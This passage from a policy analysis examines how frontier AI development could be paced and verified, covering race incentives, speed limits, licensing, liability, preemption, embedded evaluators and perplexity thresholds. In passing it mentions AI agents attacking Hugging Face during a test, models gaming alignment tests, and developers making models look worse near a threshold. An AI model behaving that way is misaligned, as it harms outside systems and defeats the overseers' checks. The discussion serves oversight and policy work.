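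4. bind each developer whatever its rivals do.

A law that left out one serious competitor would make that company the lone rusher, which wins four times out of five in the game. Legislators usually decide whom to cover by computing power and money. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Without the spending test, the law would not cover a start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell. Anthropic also suggested reviewing the thresholds every year, since developers will probably need less computing power over time to build dangerous models.

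An American law can bind a Chinese developer that sells to Americans, but it can't stop a training run in Hangzhou. Any practical plan for pacing therefore needs some policy on China, as LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues.

The law has to apply before a model's release because much of the danger arises earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a model can help build its successor months before its own release.

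If the prize is worth $100 billion, a developer in the game gains $9 billion by rushing, so the expected penalty has to exceed $9 billion. A regulator that can block the release can deter rushing with a smaller fine, because a developer that gets caught also loses the prize.

Finally, a developer should not be able to exempt itself from the law because a rival is close or careless. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies let them exempt themselves from their commitments for these reasons. A regulator might relax the rule for everyone, but that would be a public decision that a court could review.

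### What developers must already do

California, New York and the European Union all have laws aimed at the largest developers.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
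| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similar models earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; for the largest, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

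The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws as the leading state measures on frontier safety. All three mainly require transparency. None limits the pace of development, so a developer that publishes a framework, follows it and reports its accidents may build as fast as it likes.

SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models to some extent, because large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. But the $1 million fine is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which takes in that much about every six and a half minutes at its November revenue rate of roughly $80 billion a year.

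A company can also write its framework mainly to satisfy the law. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. He takes this as evidence that a developer will give the state one document and work from another if it has to.

Two Californian bills from 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who check AI companies. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state before doing audits, and let the public report their misconduct. More trustworthy auditors would make other rules easier to enforce, but neither bill sets a limit on developers.

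The European law comes closer to affecting pace, because the European Commission can have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. A 3% fine would cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion, which is a large sum but only about a quarter of the $9 billion in the example. The reporting duty is also fairly broad. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, official guidelines require developers to report a serious security breach of the model or of the equipment it runs on. However, a developer could keep a model out of Europe and still use it in California to build the next one.

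### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has asked for stronger laws as AI models have become more capable. In June 2025 he wanted a national standard that would make developers publish how they test for danger, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later, as The Decoder reports, he called for compulsory outside tests and an agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect an aircraft before it flies. His essay of 30 November 2026 went further by covering what developers do before release and how fast they progress. He proposed five principles:

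1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, test each frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
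5. Developers may not train or deploy more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, adds that the government could stop a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would have to follow a defined procedure, so that officials could not halt a company secretly or arbitrarily. The power to stop a training run is the biggest difference from the state laws. The government could use it against Anthropic even if OpenAI were only a day behind. Amodei justifies it by saying that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

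He also wants the law to leave existing liability in place. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, people harmed by AI could still sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care, even if it complied with every safety rule. The defence in the first draft of SB 813 would have shielded compliant developers from such suits.

The main technical objection is that nobody knows how to run the tests well enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists can't reliably predict what a model might do. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

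If they are right, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that a model will escape control range from 1% to 20%. If the government must prove that the model is dangerous, it will probably fail, and the developer will carry on. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, it will fail too, and the model will have to wait. The fifth principle could therefore be much stronger than the power to block, but only if it sets a standard that a developer can fail. Mowshowitz similarly worries that the major developers, which already produce risk reports and run tests, could easily game them.

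Others doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill it had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. He suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. That is a fair test, and Amodei has made it easier to apply by promising to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

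### What a 90-day wait would do

The speed limit is the most precise of the five proposals. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, which relays a report from The Hill. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction (quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). He concedes that models can't yet build their successors without people, but thinks they may be able to soon (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

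An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether every developer waits. Suppose developer A finishes a new model on day 0, and developer B finishes an equally good one on day 60. Building the next model takes 180 days with the old model's help, but only 90 with the new one's.

If A waits 90 days and B doesn't wait, B can put its new model to work on day 60, a month before A. During the wait, A's staff keep working with the old model and finish half the work by day 90. The new model then doubles their speed, so they finish the rest on day 135. B finishes on day 150. A still finishes first, but its lead shrinks from 60 days to 15.

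A and B finish together if the new model makes the work three times as fast. If it makes the work four times as fast, B finishes on day 105 and A on about day 113. The more useful a new model is for research, the more a developer loses by waiting alone, so developers are least likely to wait voluntarily when self-improvement becomes most dangerous.

If the law makes both A and B wait, and work goes twice as fast with the new model, A finishes on day 135 and B on day 195. The 60-day gap between them would be the same without the wait.

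| | A finishes the next model | B finishes the next model | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither waits | Day 90 | Day 150 | 60 days |
| Only A waits 90 days | Day 135 | Day 150 | 15 days |
| Both wait 90 days | Day 135 | Day 195 | 60 days |

A universal wait would set the companies back less than its length suggests. They could keep selling the new model, testing its safety, collecting data, building data centres and doing research with older models. In this example, a 90-day wait delays the next model by only 45 days.

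That is also a weakness. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety group CivAI, says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The example can be extended to test this. If each later model doubles the speed of research again, developer A finishes its next four models on these days:

| Length of the wait | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
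| No wait | 90 | 135 | 158 | 169 |
| 14 days | 97 | 149 | 179 | 197 |
| 60 days | 120 | 195 | 240 | 270 |
| 90 days | 135 | 225 | 270 | 315 |

A 90-day wait nearly doubles the time until the fourth model, from 169 days to 315. But progress still accelerates, because the first model takes 135 days and the fourth only 45. By then the developer finishes each model while the previous one is still waiting, so regulators would fall steadily further behind. (A doubling with every model is probably too pessimistic for now, but it is the kind of acceleration that the rule is supposed to prevent.)

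A 14-day wait achieves very little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls Anthropic's voluntary version grossly inadequate, on the optimistic assumption that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits, one per generation, would total 84 days. Extending each wait to 90 days would bring the total to almost a year and a half, though the real delay would be shorter because other work continues.

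Yoon's objection is sound if the wait has a fixed length. The wait would be more likely to work if an agency could lengthen it as progress sped up. Amodei's proposal also requires developers to meet safety standards before going further. The wait mostly gives them more time, so the law would have to rely on the standards to make their systems safe.

The law would also need careful wording to prevent loopholes. A developer could divide one large improvement into ten small ones, none of them "significant", unless the agency compared each model with the last one that had completed its wait. It could also train an older model on the new one's answers and use the older model instead. And if the wait applied only to the model's maker, a rival could buy access on release day and use the model for its own research. The rule would therefore have to cover every frontier developer that uses the model.

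### Limits based on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. The thresholds would be based on capability rather than dates, and OpenAI would set them using perplexity and other tests. At the first one, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what their models are doing.

This is better targeted than a waiting period, because it would let a developer with good safeguards continue, while one with poor safeguards could not proceed just by waiting 90 days. It resembles Amodei's fifth principle and the capability checkpoints that he favoured in September, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

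The best objection is that OpenAI does not say who would enforce the thresholds. Until someone enforces them, a developer gains by crossing one early, just as it gains by rushing in the two-developer game. OpenAI could reply that companies and scientists have to agree on a measure before any legislature can write it into law, and it has already published its own scores. That order is reasonable, as long as the company then supports a law with an enforcer.

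### Licences

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains, uses or releases a model. In May 2026, the Trump administration considered something like this for releases, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the review of new drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. But the president's order of 2 June set up only voluntary access and expressly did not authorise compulsory licences.

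The closest thing to a licence now before Congress is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. Under the bill, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before its release. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model, and could take 30 more. After that, the developer could generally release it only if the developer carried out the agency's recommendations.

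A licensing agency needs enough expertise to know when to refuse a license. Aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of engineering experience, but nobody has a settled test for whether an AI system will stay under control. An agency that lacks staff or expertise will either approve everything or hold up harmless models for months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, had a budget of only $15 million in June, according to Trahan's office.

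Supporters can answer that more money would help the centre hire experts. A House draft published that month would have raised its budget to $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government scale. Gottheimer's bill would find experts by giving the review to the National Security Agency, since outside testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. The bill also prevents long delays by letting a developer release its model if the agency misses the deadline, but this means a model could be released before its review is finished. Because the bill covers only release, it would not stop a developer from using an unreviewed model to build the next one. Requiring a licence to start training would close that gap, but the agency would then have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

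### Liability and insurance

Representative Ro Khanna wants compulsory liability and criminal penalties for developers whose AI breaks the law, and a ban on self-improving AI (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). Liability has a large advantage over licences, because the government doesn't have to decide in advance which precautions are enough. A developer that expects to pay for damage its AI causes will look for the cheapest way to prevent it.

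But a company can't pay more in damages than it has, and after the worst disasters there might be no courts to make it pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has assets of $200 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the expected cost to the developer is only $2 billion, so the developer would refuse to spend $3 billion on a precaution that removed the risk completely.

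Compulsory insurance could deal with part of this problem. If developers had to buy cover before training a model, insurers would charge careless ones more, and developers would pay for the risk before anything went wrong. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base a price on, and none could cover $1 trillion alone. The nuclear industry's arrangement, in which every operator contributes after a serious accident at any plant, would spread the cost and give each developer a financial reason to watch the others.

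Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* raises a different objection, that in earlier foundational industries, such as railways and electricity, American law ended or severely limited providers' liability for what others did with their products. But it accepts that many of these companies remained liable for their own misconduct. If a model breaks into a stranger's computers during its developer's own test, that looks much more like misconduct by the developer than misuse by a customer.

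Amodei thinks liability and regulation are both necessary, and the speed of the race is a reason to agree with him. A lawsuit can take years, while a leading model stays in first place for about seven weeks. Liability can make every developer more careful, but it cannot stop a particular training run.

### A ban on superintelligence

A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and could review models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), staff at several leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

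Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action to force a company to dissolve. A dissolved company can't benefit from winning the race, so this is the only proposal whose penalty clearly exceeds the gain from rushing. The bill also covers development as well as release, and applies regardless of what rivals do.

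It is less clear what the bill would ban. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version, under which a system has to exceed people in most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, a criterion that is closer to the real concern but much harder to test for.

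Clearer wording could solve that problem. The strongest objection to an American ban is that it would not stop China. Amodei rejects even a pause partly for this reason. The American lead has averaged seven months, so a pause of a year or more could use up all of it.

Sanders and Casar reply first that their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Second, they argue that if nobody can control such a system, the country that builds it first gains nothing. Common Dreams quotes Sanders comparing the situation to driving toward a cliff, where the driver should brake, not merely slow down. The second reply is convincing if the danger is as great as he believes. But if careful developers can make superintelligence safe, the ban would give up enormous benefits and perhaps leave them to a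 rival government.

Amodei disagrees with Sanders and Casar less about the next year than their language suggests. Both sides would let the government stop a training run, and would make developers meet public standards before continuing. But Amodei would allow development to go on while the government wrote those standards, and Sanders and Casar would not.

### May the states go further?

Preemption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has delayed AI legislation more than any technical question. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump tried to weaken state laws with a December 2025 executive order, which created a task force to challenge them in court, but other parts of the plan had stalled months later.

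Supporters of preemption argue that developers cannot easily follow 50 state rulebooks. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that such a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time. The patchwork is still small for frontier safety. New York revised its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and a developer that meets the stricter deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet the other too.

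In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal rules in return for a freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. The audits and the freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, states could still have regulated how people use AI, and victims could still have sued under common law.

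The audits and daily fines would have been stronger than anything in SB 53, but the draft could have overridden that law and similar ones, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

In July the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Even at that rate, fines for a single violation would reach only $900 million after 90 days. The document also describes emergency orders to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which the government would have to justify if the developer appealed. According to ARI's *FRONTIER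 Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the bill still barred states from imposing new duties on developers to prevent catastrophes and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A floor suits a race in which nobody yet knows which precautions will work. If California adopted a 120-day wait after a new accident, every developer that did business there would have to follow it, so none would gain an advantage over the others. A federal ceiling would force California to wait for Congress. The industry has a better case for a single rule on reporting forms and audit procedures, where differences between states add cost without making anyone safer.

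### Where Congress stands

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills, and the next Congress will decide what happens to them. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. She also planned to add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was prepared to go ahead without him.

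Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the law firm considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain, because Trump can veto it.

Supporters need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, which would take four Republicans. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Trump would veto whatever Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate.

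Export controls are more likely to pass. The National reports that Amodei supports three bills to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. These measures might protect the American lead, which would make a domestic slowdown less risky, but they would not slow any American developer.

The states may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and they could copy the existing California and New York laws. But those laws don't limit how developers use new models before release, or give the state the power to stop a company that ignores such a limit. A state would have to add both to affect the pace of the race.

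## Could compliance be checked, at home and abroad?

A limit on the pace of AI development works only if someone can tell when a developer breaks it. The lower the odds of getting caught, the larger the penalty has to be. Inspectors could check some limits today if developers let them in. Other limits depend on measurements that nobody has agreed on yet, and developers in a rival country are harder to check than those at home.

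### What inspectors would have to see

Outsiders could confirm very little about Anthropic's six-week delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Some independent evidence exists, because Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay a new base model for more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

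An agreement on pace would have to cover large training runs, the use of new models in research and elsewhere inside the company, and the safeguards in place before each capability threshold. Training runs are the easiest to check because they occupy many chips for weeks or months, and an inspector with access to the company's records could quickly confirm that one had not begun before January. The rule would still need to define a large run. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

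It is harder to check how a developer uses a model in research. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and the company decides what counts as such work. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to find out why a training run keeps becoming unstable. The answer might make the next model safer, more capable or both. A log would show that the engineer used the model, but not whether that use broke the rule.

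Outsiders who watch only a company's products can't see the models it keeps for internal use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People often misjudge their own productivity, but even a much smaller gain would matter to a rule on AI self-improvement.

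Safeguards are the hardest to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. A model may also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. An inspector can therefore confirm that a developer ran every required test, but not that a model that passes them is safe.

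### Evaluators inside the company

Regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to these examiners, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which a bank can't do.

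On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. The evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

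CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand cuts in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly object to the cuts as long as it does not reveal the removed material.

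These terms came out of a dispute. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about limits and redactions. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. To reduce that risk, METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

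Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers the company is developing. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier will see more than SecureBio does and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

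External evaluators worked under tighter terms at OpenAI, in a pilot review that ended before the September commitments. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to study how it monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose any removals. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that OpenAI had not yet presented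 its own plan for embedded evaluators.

Six people is also a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind their methods. Six evaluators would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell still prefers the arrangement to nothing, and would judge it by whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models improve.

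### How much can an evaluator tell the public?

A separate METR project at Anthropic shows how trade secrets limit what evaluators can report. Between August and October, METR measured how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

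METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing parts. Readers therefore cannot check one of the most important findings, that METR saw no obstacle likely to stop the acceleration.

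Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He has a point, but the same argument could justify withholding almost any embarrassing fact about research, so someone other than the company should decide when it applies.

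Checking compliance usually requires less disclosure than assessing risk. An evaluator wouldn't have to describe the model or the research to say that Anthropic had kept its 14-day rule. A law could also require that the full evidence go to a government agency and that the public get only the conclusion and the reasons for any redactions. The agency would need staff who could understand the evidence, and strong protection against theft, since its files would contain the secrets of every leading developer.

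Evaluators are already willing to disagree with the companies they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An agreement on the pace of development would need someone to make this kind of judgement and a rule for what happens next, whereas METR can only publish its opinion.

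Even excellent access may not produce an estimate precise enough for a rule. METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. If a law capped developers at 1.5 times their pace in that earlier period, METR's evidence would be consistent with both full compliance and double the permitted speed. A law meant to limit the pace of AI development would therefore need to restrict something easier to measure.

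### Why a fixed limit on computation weakens

A tripwire is a measurement that, once it passes a set value, requires a developer to stop and prove its safeguards. The most familiar is training computation, the number of operations used to train a model, which already helps determine which developers the Californian and EU laws cover. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it begins, and inspectors can compare that figure with the number of chips used and their electricity consumption.

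A fixed limit on computation loosens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would, after two years, allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ when legislators wrote the rule. Even with yearly reviews, the limit would loosen almost threefold between reviews.

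Automated AI research makes this worse. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. OpenAI attributes its own acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. In both explanations, better methods matter a great deal, and a cap on computation leaves developers free to keep improving them.

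Lowering the cap over time could offset this, but an agency would have to estimate how efficient the best methods are, and developers keep those methods secret. Computation is more useful for deciding which training runs to inspect than which models are dangerous.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to measure the results of training instead of the inputs. Language models predict text one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the token that actually comes next.

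Suppose a text has only two tokens to predict. Model A gives the first correct token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the same as for two predictions of 1/4 each, so the model's perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Model B gives both correct tokens a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

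In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity for several of the company's models on text they had not seen in training, mostly OpenAI's own computer code. The perplexities in the table were calculated assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in this field.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
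| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that perplexity will stay informative when other tests do not, since GPT-4-era models had largely mastered the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Perplexity also measures progress whether people or AI systems did the research. He thinks AI could produce a rapid flood of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

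He therefore wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Perplexity also suits this purpose because developers can forecast it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final score on its internal code from much smaller training runs. An inspector could ask for a forecast before a large run and compare it with the score as training went on. But nobody can forecast which abilities a given score will bring. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that these capabilities would appear at these levels.

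### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses progress made after pretraining, including the large gains from teaching models to reason step by step. Finally, some text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a large gain in intelligence may improve the score only slightly.

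The third weakness would have mattered a great deal in recent years. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Companies' models can split the same text into different tokens, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the word "unsafe" a probability of 1/4. The first treats it as one token and has a perplexity of 4. The second splits it into "un" and "safe", gives each part a probability of 1/2, and has a perplexity of 2, which looks much better even though both models predicted the word equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which means dividing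 the total uncertainty in bits by the length of the text in bytes. Both models would then score a third of a bit per byte, because the total is two bits and the word is six bytes long.

Suleyman has also shown that comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test and reported 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was easy because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI. Other companies would need a common test set that none of them could train on, so an independent body would have to keep it.

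A binding limit on perplexity would also give a developer near the threshold a reason to make its model look worse, whereas developers now want the lowest score possible. If the test consisted of computer code, the developer could leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. Only someone with access to the training data would be likely to notice, so the limit would work best alongside embedded evaluators.

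Anthropic has not published comparable scores. Mowshowitz calls on it to do so, but notes that the company is in a quiet period until 14 December, following its stock market listing, and that securities law makes new disclosures risky during that time. He adds that Anthropic prefers to test capabilities directly but has not named a concrete alternative. Direct tests measure the danger itself, for example whether a model can break into a well-defended network. A sensible agreement would use computation to identify the runs to watch, perplexity as an early warning, and tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what to do next.

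### Looking into another country's data centres

American evaluators can work at Anthropic because Anthropic lets them in. An agreement with China would have to work despite much more suspicion. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, and sorts them by how much cooperation they need from the suspected country.

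Satellite images and power monitoring need little or no cooperation from the party being checked. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 chips then needs 150 megawatts, and the electrical and cooling equipment for that much power is large and hard to hide. But an inspector can't tell from power use with any certainty whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A government could also spread the work across ten smaller sites, each of which would look ordinary.

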